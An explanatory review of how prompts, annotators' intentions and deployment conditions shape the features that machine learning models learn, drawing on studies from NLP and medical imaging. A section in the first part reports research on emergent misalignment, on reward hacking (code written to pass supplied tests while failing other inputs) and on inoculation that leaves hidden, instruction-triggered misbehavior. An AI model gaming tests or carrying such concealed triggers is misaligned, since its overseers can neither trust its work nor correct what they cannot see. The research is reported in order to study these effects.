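When the instruction named the category, people were perfect on all but one task. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, large models trained with human feedback, came close. The other models did relatively poorly, including the original davinci, which was also large but lacked that training, and smaller models that had it. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that instructions helped text-davinci-002 but not davinci. These models are old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the comparison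 shows that the same instruction can settle the task for one learner and not for another.

In a further experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave models and human participants no helpful description but up to twenty labeled examples, enough to make the intended feature almost certain. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, though Tamkin and colleagues warn that the participants may have been tired or distracted. All the models did considerably worse than an ideal learner that always answers correctly once the examples identify the feature.

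The researchers then fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four tasks and tested it on the other two, where it performed as well as text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied didn't help. The original davinci had therefore lacked training in resolving ambiguity, which a small set of ambiguous prompts could provide.

### Words in the training data

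Words can also affect what a model learns when training changes its weights. Betley and colleagues (2025), for example, studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this misbehavior did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

The stated purpose changes which explanation fits the examples. Giving insecure code to someone who wants ordinary programming help is consistent with a general tendency to harm users, but giving similar code to a teacher who wants to show students a security flaw is helpful. The control suggests that words alongside the examples can change which feature a model learns, but only if the model already understands them. A learner that knew no English would have no way to connect the teacher's request with good intentions.

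*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) uses a similar idea to train on flawed examples without teaching the flaw. The method changes the training prompts to explicitly request the unwanted behavior. One such behavior is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task intends. For example, it may write code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. The researchers kept such code in the training data but added a request for code that works only on those tests. The trained model was then less likely to write such code when nobody asked for it.

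Requests worked better when they strongly produced the behavior before fine-tuning. This is further evidence that the method depends on what the model already understands. A likely explanation is that a model that can already write bad code on request has little to learn from examples of it, while a model that doesn't understand the request has to change its general behavior to fit them.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the intervention earlier, to between pretraining and the final training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one model that had received the intervention had an average misalignment rate of 21 percent on tests similar to the fine-tuning data, compared with 49 percent for a model without it. On less similar tests, the rates were 17 and 41 percent. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar tests and about equally well on the others.

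Inoculation can also hide a problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Some harmless instructions later caused these models to misbehave on unrelated questions, but had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code. The researchers also tried the training instruction itself, but misbehavior under it is harder to interpret because it openly asks for malice.

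If every training example contains the same request, the data don't determine how the model should behave when the request is missing or slightly different. Both "misbehave only when someone asks for malice" and "misbehave when the instruction resembles the one from training" fit the examples. The model's understanding of the request makes the first rule more likely but doesn't exclude the second.

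*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes the same risk, that the original request or a close paraphrase can bring the misbehavior back. One method it studies continues training with the request present, but treats the answers the model gives without the request as correct. This adds labels for cases that the inoculated examples left open.

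## What annotators' intentions can settle

Task instructions affect a dataset only through the people who follow them. At least three people may have intentions that bear on a label. The writer of "The pizza was good" has a meaning in mind, the annotator means to apply some standard to the sentence, and the task's designer wants the labels to depend on a particular property. If the writer was being sarcastic, an annotator who sees only the sentence will probably still label it positive. That label is wrong if the designer wanted to know what the writer felt, but not if the designer wanted to know how most readers would take the sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a similar choice in inference tasks between "speaker meaning" and "sentence meaning", and cite work that favors the first.

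The designer decides whether to defer to writers or annotators, so in that respect the designer's intention comes first. But designers rarely label many examples themselves, so the labels follow their intention only as far as the annotators understand and share it.

### Same label, different reasons

The four labeled reviews fit both an annotator who judges sentiment and one who sorts by dish, and real annotators also choose the same label for different reasons. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, asked people to label 122 sentence pairs from MNLI and explain every label they chose. In one pair, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who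 hates dead plants probably loves summer. If the speaker had not mentioned how winter looks, only the first reason would still support the label.

Jiang and colleagues found such differences in 16 of the 122 pairs. They had chosen most of the pairs because earlier annotators disagreed about them, so the rate may be lower in ordinary data.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted explanations from two datasets into eight types of reasoning, such as relying on word meaning or noting that the premise doesn't mention something, and compared four annotators in each dataset. When all four chose the same label, their agreement on the type of reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.76 in the first dataset and 0.62 in the second. When they split over all three labels, it was 0.50 and 0.54. In the second dataset, agreement on a label is therefore weak evidence that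 annotators reasoned alike. Annotators also had individual habits. One drew on background knowledge to make an inference in 54 percent of their explanations, while two others did so in 20 percent or less.

A person's reasons can change while their label stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports a study in which the same annotators judged hypotheses against a text and against an image. It compares 850 pairs of explanations for items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions. In 234 pairs the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in 157 they kept the label but gave a different reason.

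### Habits that designers didn't ask for

Annotators often write the examples as well as the labels, and dataset designers can unintentionally influence what they write. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examines the instructions for 14 language datasets, most of them for question answering. On average, 72.7 percent of the sample questions in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and so did 60.5 percent of the examples annotators wrote. One dataset was meant to test common sense about how long events last. All three of its sample questions began with "how long", and so did 87.6 percent of the questions collected, although annotators could have asked "What is the duration of…" instead.

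The pattern might just be the natural way to ask. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten people write questions for two of the tasks, with and without sample questions in the instructions. For one task, "How long" appeared in 68 percent of the questions written with samples and 38 percent of those written without. For the other, "What is the name" appeared in 32 percent with samples and 8 percent without. The test was small, but it suggests that the samples caused much of the repetition. Some of it would have occurred anyway, since "How long" was common even without samples.

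A repeated phrase narrows the range of inputs the data cover, even when it doesn't predict the answer and so isn't a shortcut. A rule that works only for questions of that form can then fit most of the examples. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, a model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. After training on all the questions, it scored 76.0 and 78.9. The model was therefore able to answer the other questions, but had not learned to do so from the common ones alone.

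Annotators also have individual habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether knowing who wrote an example helps a model answer it. They fine-tuned BERT on three datasets, with and without a code identifying the writer. The code raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 52.2 to 56.4 percent, even though no designer would want the answer to a science question to depend on who wrote it. It also raised accuracy on MNLI from 82.9 to 84.5 percent. A rise from 53.6 to 55.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, could have been due to chance.

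A model can often identify who wrote an example without being given the writer's ID code, especially when a few people write most of the examples. BERT recognized the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but it scored below 0.5 on MNLI's writers.

Geva and colleagues then tested the models on writers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size for all five groups of new writers. Results on the other datasets were mixed. The new writers might have written harder questions, so the researchers moved some of a writer's examples into the training data while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples hardly changed on MNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had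 lacked exposure to the writer's habits.

Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets. This would expose a rule that depends on one writer's style, but not a rule that depends on a habit all the writers share, such as writing "sleeping" to contradict a caption.

### Disagreement that remains with more annotators

Designers usually treat disagreement among annotators as noise and take a majority vote. If the disagreement comes from random mistakes, adding annotators makes the vote more reliable. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is noise, using about 500 sentence pairs from five inference datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate on a sliding scale how likely the hypothesis was given the premise. After they removed unreliable work, an average of 39 ratings per pair remained.

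Random mistakes should produce a single cluster of ratings around the right answer. The researchers set aside ten ratings for each pair, fitted one or more bell curves to the rest, and checked which fit better predicted the ten. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20 percent had a substantial second one. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. More annotators would measure each group's size more precisely, and a majority vote would select the more popular reading, but neither would show which reading the designer intended.

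More context didn't reduce disagreement either. In a second experiment, the variance of people's ratings rose from 0.34 when they compared single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain some of this increase. But the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger for sentences than for single words, and careless reading alone would probably not produce clusters.

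Discussion might resolve some disagreements that voting can't. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes disagreement in its data to workers' difficulty in imagining a different scenario, and suggests that they could reach a consensus by sharing what they had imagined. But that consensus could still differ from what the designer wanted.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions brief, so their results don't show that people would still disagree under detailed ones. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) lists three sources of disagreement: uncertainty about what the sentences mean, annotators' behavior, and underspecified guidelines, which a designer can improve.

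### One standard or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset designers should decide in advance whether they want annotators' own judgments. In the descriptive approach, annotators say what they personally think, and the dataset works like a survey. A researcher who studies opinions about hate speech needs this approach. A company that enforces a content policy needs the prescriptive approach, in which all annotators apply one standard from written guidelines.

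To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All the annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
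| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given only a short definition agreed no more than those who gave their personal opinion, so the details of the guidelines raised agreement. This is good evidence that a designer can get annotators to apply a standard they wouldn't all have chosen themselves. It is weaker evidence about why annotators chose the labels they did. If most of the hateful posts contained the same few slurs, annotators who looked only for those slurs would also agree with each other.

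The choice also affects what disagreement means. Under the prescriptive approach, it shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators will sometimes have to use their own judgment. Under the descriptive approach, disagreement can reflect either different beliefs or mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates what an annotator believes the label to be from how reliably they express that belief. It allows for annotators who find different aspects of an example relevant, but a model of labels alone can't identify those aspects.

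### Highlights and explanations

Designers can ask annotators for their reasons, for example by having them highlight the words that support each label. Researchers call these highlighted words a rationale. Suppose an annotator highlights "good" in "The pizza was good", "not good" in "The sushi was not good", and the corresponding words in the other two labeled reviews. If the designer takes this to mean that the dish never matters, only the sentiment rule remains of the sixteen possible rules.

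But that conclusion goes beyond what the annotator marked. Someone who ignores the dish in four reviews might consider it in a fifth. A highlight also doesn't show which property of the word is relevant, so highlighting "good" is compatible with a rule about four-letter adjectives.

It is also unclear how to train a neural network on highlights. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that the network's internal features don't correspond neatly to individual words. They also found that words people consider irrelevant can still predict the label. They took movie reviews that editors had revised to reverse the sentiment, removed every passage the editors had changed, and trained classifiers on the rest. The remaining text was compatible with either label, but three classifiers simpler than BERT still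 got 58 to 60 percent of complete test reviews right, while BERT did no better than guessing.

Written explanations can convey more than highlights. In one of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, the premise is that most pundits side with the journalist George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that this stance has won him a very large following among pundits. Some annotators considered whether the following was large, and others considered whether the air strikes were the reason for it. Highlights might not have shown that they were answering different questions. The explanations also showed that annotators had misread the sentences in six responses.

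An explanation is better evidence if the person who wrote it also chose the label. For e-SNLI, an earlier collection of explanations for SNLI, workers explained labels they had been given, so they may have been justifying someone else's choice. Even people who explain their own labels may not know what influenced them. A worker who associates "sleeping" with contradictions is unlikely to mention it. Jiang and colleagues also asked annotators to provide new information and not just repeat the sentences, which could have encouraged more elaborate reasons than the ones behind a quick judgment.

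### Edits that change the label

Another method is to ask annotators what would have to change for the label to be different. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise 2,440 movie reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes.

Four such edits are enough for the restaurant reviews. If an editor swaps "good" and "bad" in each labeled review and reverses its label, the edits produce the four missing reviews with their sentiment labels and refute all fifteen other rules. The rule about four-letter adjectives survives because the swap also changes the number of letters in the adjective.

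Adding the edited movie reviews to the training data made classifiers less dependent on irrelevant words. In the original reviews, "romantic" had predicted praise and "horror" had predicted criticism. Editors left such words alone, so in the combined data each word appeared with both labels and no longer helped predict the sentiment. The table gives accuracy on the original reviews, then on the edited ones.

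| Training data | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original reviews | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their revisions | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

Doubling the number of ordinary reviews improved accuracy on the revised reviews much less than adding the edits did. Some of the improvement from the edits may come from similarities between those used for training and those used for testing. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3 percent of the time, so the edits had recognizable patterns. Results on other data are therefore more persuasive. Compared with training on the same number of unedited reviews, training with the edits raised accuracy on Amazon product reviews from 65.9 to 82.7 percent for the LSTM and from 80.0 to 85.1 percent for BERT.

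Edits are still only a partial record of what the editor considered relevant. When two people revised the same review, only 25.5 percent of the places changed by either were changed by both, and the overlap was smaller for longer reviews. An edit shows one way to reverse the label, so it can miss other things the label depends on. The editor also knew to avoid unnecessary changes, so leaving "pizza" alone was a judgment about relevance, but a system trained on the pairs receives only two more labeled examples.

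In their work on contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's designers edit the test examples themselves, because the intended phenomena can be hard to explain to crowd workers. The designers first list what the task should test, then edit examples accordingly. The work takes one person about a week for 1,000 examples.

Models did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets the researchers tested. For four of the datasets, they also tested people who hadn't written the edits. On movie reviews, human accuracy fell by 0.4 points and BERT's by 9.6. People's largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading test where the model's score fell by 15.1. The edited examples may be slightly harder, but that doesn't account for most of the models' drop.

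A model's errors sometimes indicate which rule it has learned. One program for analyzing grammar had to decide whether a phrase attaches to the verb or the noun before it, as in "They demanded talks with great urgency" and "They demanded talks with local US commanders". The program got both sentences right in only 17.3 percent of such pairs. It had mostly learned whether the verb or the noun usually goes with the preposition, and it ignored the rest of the phrase.

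Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A wrong answer shows that a model doesn't always follow the intended rule, but right answers can't confirm that it follows the rule everywhere, because nobody can label every possible variation. The edits in a contrast set are useful only because the designers already know which rule they intend and which mistakes to look for.

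### Labels from language models

Language models now do some of this work. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues consider minimal edits too simplistic and use a language model to rewrite reviews more freely with a chosen sentiment. Training on these rewrites worked better than training on human edits in some settings. But a free rewrite changes many features at once, so comparing it with the original reveals less about which change mattered.

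*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly use language models to generate labels, reasons and simulated human responses. It is often unclear whose intention such a label reflects. The model may follow the designer's prompt, imitate annotators whose work was in its training data, or apply a standard that its developers taught it. The hypotheses GPT-4 wrote for inference tasks contained many of the same artifacts as those written by SNLI's workers, so a model can reproduce human habits that no designer wanted. A designer who wants to survey opinion can't treat a model's label as anyone's personal judgment, though it may help predict one.

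Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle which features it used. Jiang and colleagues found that only about 60 percent of the explanations from a version of GPT-3 were both plausible and consistent with the label. Newer models may well write better explanations, but a plausible explanation may not describe what produced the label. A designer who suspects that a model is using the pizza rule can learn more by changing "pizza" to "sushi" and checking whether the label changes.

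## What expected deployment can settle

Changing "pizza" to "sushi" can show that a system relies on the dish, but not whether that is a problem. Under one proposal, a feature is acceptable if it still predicts the label on the deployment distribution, meaning the inputs the system will receive in use and how often each occurs. The pizza rule makes no mistakes if the review system only ever runs on the website that publishes four sentences, but it is a shortcut if the system will also have to label "The sushi was good".

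The proposal is attractive because it replaces a question about what someone meant with one that researchers can test. They can collect examples from deployment, label them and count the mistakes.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The X-ray example that Geirhos and colleagues describe comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia.

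| Hospital system | X-rays | Labeled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

A network trained to detect pneumonia on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those two systems, but 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random scan with pneumonia than to a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

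Much of the 0.931 could have come from telling the two hospital systems apart. Zech and colleagues also tried a trivial model that ignored the image and ranked each scan by its hospital system's pneumonia rate. If *a* is the share of pneumonia scans that come from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of the other scans that do, this ranking has an AUC of

(1 + *a* − *b*)/2,

counting ties as half. The rates in the table imply that *a* is about 0.92 and *b* about 0.20 in the combined test set, which gives 0.86. The trivial model's measured AUC was 0.861.

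Knowing which hospital system a scan came from can't help rank two scans from the same system. The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone. Its AUC in Indiana, 0.815, was no worse than either. The combined test had therefore exaggerated how well the network could recognize pneumonia anywhere, and the network probably didn't get worse at it in Indiana.

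To test this explanation, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5 percent, but the share of cases from each system varied.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC on both systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
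| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on the combined test as the hospital system became more predictive of the label. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for its highest and lowest scores overlap.

The metal token comes from another part of the study, in which Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system. It was right for more than 99.9 percent of the scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH. A map of the image regions that influenced it highlighted a token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Geirhos and colleagues and Bell and Wang both say the pneumonia network learned to detect this token, but the experiment didn't show that. Covering the token might not have hidden the hospital system either, because in an average NIH scan, about 36 of 49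 image regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95 percent confidence.

A network can represent where a scan came from without using that information for a diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends checking whether the network uses a suspected cue by changing that cue while keeping the clinical content the same. It also describes a test of 20 models on tissue images from 34 medical centers, in which several models grouped images more strongly by center than by biology.

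Other systems have also done worse on data from outside the setting where they were developed, by varying amounts. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found such a drop in all six studies it compared. One system's specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94 to 70 percent. Another system's accuracy fell only from 92.3 to 91.1 percent.

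### The same hospitals under the same practices

If people use the pneumonia system only at Mount Sinai and the NIH, with the same kinds of patients, scanners and tokens, the token will keep predicting the label. The token is therefore acceptable under the proposal.

This conclusion is reasonable if the hospitals' pneumonia rates really differ. Suppose a certain shadow is five times as likely in a scan with pneumonia as in one without. A patient with that shadow then has about a 72 percent chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 6 percent chance at the NIH. A system that ignored the hospital would give a misleading estimate for patients with the shadow at one or both hospitals.

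But the token helps to rank patients only when the ranking includes scans from both places. It could help a service that reads all the scans in one queue, but not a doctor deciding which Mount Sinai patients to see first, because it identifies the same hospital for all of them. Networks trained on one system's scans had AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, about the same as the network trained on both. Two deployments at the same hospitals can therefore differ in whether the token is useful.

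The labels are a further problem. Most Mount Sinai scans came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so many of these patients probably did have pneumonia. But the program that labeled the scans also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility. The token therefore partly predicts how the program converts reports into labels, and it would keep predicting Mount Sinai's labels indefinitely without being equally good evidence of disease. Testing a feature in deployment requires labels that the users trust, and more labels from the original source may not qualify.

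Restricting the system to one hospital doesn't remove such cues. Within Mount Sinai, the pneumonia rate on portable scans was 41.1 percent for inpatients and 32.8 percent for emergency patients, and a network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colors. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

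### Cues that are missing when people need them

A deployment distribution also has to specify when people will use the system. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube, so tubes appear in many scans labeled as pneumothorax. This correlation may hold in every hospital, and Zech and colleagues warn that models using such cues "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical value. The relevant scans are those of patients nobody has diagnosed yet. A patient who arrives at an emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung has no tube, so a system that looks for tubes might miss the condition.

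Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, studied a similar mistake in predicting hospital deaths. They trained three simple models using only the diagnostic codes that hospitals use for billing. On later admissions, the models had AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976. The most informative codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". But hospitals finalize these codes only after a patient has left or died, so a doctor who wanted a prediction during the stay would not have them.

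Testing on later admissions did not expose the problem, because those records also contained information added after the fact. Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 published prediction models based on the same database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something during a hospital stay, 37 used that stay's codes, although both databases' documentation warns against this. The researchers did not observe any of these models in use, but their argument depends only on when the codes become available, so it is hard to dispute for this database. In other databases, a code with a reliable time stamp could be legitimate.

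A test can also use the right kind of input but draw it from different people than the system will see in deployment. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for a system that screens photographs of the eye for 15 diseases. Some patients had photographs in both the training and test sets, so recognizing a patient could help predict the label. When the researchers kept each patient's photographs in the same set, the average AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.934, and the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.931 to 0.623. In a small clinical check, the system was right in 64.7 percent of 68 cases. Healthy eyes were also much more common in that check than in the original test, so memorized patients are only part of the explanation for the weaker result.

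### Naming the distribution

Researchers often appeal to future use when they call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang coded 287 machine learning papers by the reasons each gave for this judgment. A paper could give more than one.

| Reason for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't generalize to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
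| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 | 18% |
| It isn't causal | 12 | 4% |

The counts depend on the coders' judgment, since many papers gave their reasons only loosely. Bell and Wang also found that researchers rarely name the distributions a model should generalize to.

The requirement that a feature predict the label across distributions can't cover every possible distribution. "Good" predicts praise on most review sites, but it would predict complaints on a site that published only "not good" reviews. Any feature with exceptions can fail this way, because some possible distribution contains only the exceptions. A feature that fully determines the label, such as praise in the sentiment task, still predicts it under every distribution, but only because someone has already decided that the task is about sentiment. If the labels can change too, praise fails when someone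 sorts the reviews by dish. Bell and Wang compare requiring a feature to hold under every distribution to Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, and conclude that this would make every correlation spurious.

Narrower phrases such as "natural" changes or "real-world" conditions still cover many different conditions. Bell and Wang point out that a correlation in photographs may hold in another city but fail on another continent. They cite a suggestion that developers, intended users and others with different interests should each define tests. This would make it harder for a developer to choose only convenient conditions, but the groups could still disagree about which conditions matter.

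Once someone specifies a distribution, researchers can sample from it. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 posts at random from everything published on Twitter on September 21, 2022, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. They scored hate speech detectors by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged posts that are actually hateful, averaged over looser and stricter detector settings. The detectors averaged 87.2 percent on artificial test sentences, 40 percent on existing academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random posts.

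Offensive language was one misleading cue. Among the 50 posts that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful, an average of 32.3 percent were offensive but not hateful. Some neutral posts also scored highly because they quoted hate speech to report or criticize it.

Part of the drop would have occurred even if every cue had worked as before, because only 0.7 percent of the random posts were hateful. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of hateful posts and 5 percent of the others. If 30 percent of posts are hateful, 87 percent of the flagged posts are hateful. If 0.7 percent of posts are hateful, only 10 percent of the flagged posts are. For a moderator, a drop like this is still a failure in deployment, but it doesn't show that the detector learned the wrong feature.

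### When deployment changes

Twitter today differs from Twitter on one day in 2022, and a deployed system can itself cause some of the changes. The ink marks in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-cancer example are good evidence in old photographs because they record a doctor's opinion. If clinics use the system to help form that opinion, they will take the photographs before anyone has drawn the marks.

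*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization. None kept its pre-deployment performance, although nobody retrained the models or changed their intended use. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, often worsened before the ability to rank patients did. The decline was more strongly associated with changes in which data were available, and when, than with changes in the patients. The study is observational and the systems are anonymous, so it doesn't identify the cues that stopped working. But it shows that a feature could pass a test at the hospital where it will be used and still fail there later.

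Clinicians also respond to a system's output. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to a system even when their own judgment would have been correct. This bias could make a bad feature look good. Suppose the pneumonia system gives high scores to any scan with Mount Sinai's token, and radiologists there start mentioning pneumonia in more reports because of those scores. If the reports supply the labels, the token will predict them better than before. The proposal would then accept the token partly because the system had influenced the labels used to test it.

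### Features that coincide in deployment

If two features give the same answer on every input the system will ever receive, as equal sides and equal angles do in triangles, accuracy in deployment gives no reason to prefer either. This is often harmless. For example, someone who only wants correct labels from the four-sentence website has no reason to care whether the system uses the dish or the sentiment.

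Features that usually, but not always, occur together are more troublesome, because high average accuracy can hide errors on the exceptions. Some models try to infer a tumor's molecular features from images of its tissue. Dawood, Branson and colleagues found strong dependencies among these features across several types of cancer in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. These dependencies led models to learn a mixture of signals, and accuracy for one feature varied substantially with the status of others. If the same features usually occur together in future patients, overall accuracy could stay high while the models perform poorly on patients in whom they don't. The deployment distribution includes those patients, but someone must decide to measure accuracy on them separately.

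A benchmark meant as evidence of understanding has to specify which features a model should use, even if those features always predict the same labels in deployment. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a productive cough and fever, which often accompany it, instead of interpreting the X-ray. Those symptoms will remain useful evidence in clinics, and doctors use them too. They are a shortcut only if the test is supposed to show that the model can read the image. Most of the models tested in that paper scored above the 20 percent expected from guessing even without the images. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) points out that a headline score measures how well a model predicts but doesn't show what evidence it used. Gardner and colleagues make the same distinction when they accept "amazing" as a cue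 for classifying real reviews but not for testing whether a machine understands them.

A defender of the proposal could reply that a claim of understanding covers more inputs than any one deployment. Anyone who says that a model can read X-rays implies that it could also read them for patients without a cough, so the test should include such patients. This is a good way to make the claim testable. But these patients are added because of what the claim means, not because a forecast shows that they will visit the clinic, so the choice of test cases again depends on the designer's intention.

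### Accurate but harmful features

A system sometimes shouldn't use a feature even if it predicts well throughout deployment. Bell and Wang give the example of online comments that mention minority groups. These groups receive a lot of abuse, so the correlation between these mentions and toxicity is real and stable. A system that uses it will also penalize people who mention the groups innocently, including members describing themselves.

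Suppose 30 percent of comments that mention a certain group are toxic, compared with 5 percent of other comments. An ambiguous phrase is four times as likely in a toxic comment as in a harmless one, whether or not the comment mentions the group. A comment with the phrase then has about a 63 percent chance of being toxic if it mentions the group and a 17 percent chance if it doesn't. A system that removes anything above 50 percent will delete comments with the phrase only when they mention the group. That policy makes the fewest mistakes overall, but all the wrongly deleted comments with this phrase mention the group.

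One could try to include this in the proposal by counting some mistakes as worse than others, but one can't tell how much worse from the frequencies of future comments. Leaving the ambiguous comments up also does harm, because most of those that mention the group are abusive and its members may be the targets. Someone has to weigh wrongful deletion against abuse, however accurate the forecast of deployment is.

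Not every feature connected with a sensitive characteristic is harmful in this way. In a widely used dataset of celebrity photographs, 95 percent of the people with blond hair are women, so systems trained to recognize hair color tend to use gender as well. Bell and Wang think this is unlikely to cause much harm through stereotyping. They are more concerned about an image generator that shows mostly women when asked for a nurse and mostly men when asked for a CEO. Most nurses are women and most heads of large American companies are men, so the generator would be following patterns that hold outside its training data. Whether it should follow them depends on whether its developers want the pictures to reflect who holds these jobs now or who could hold them.
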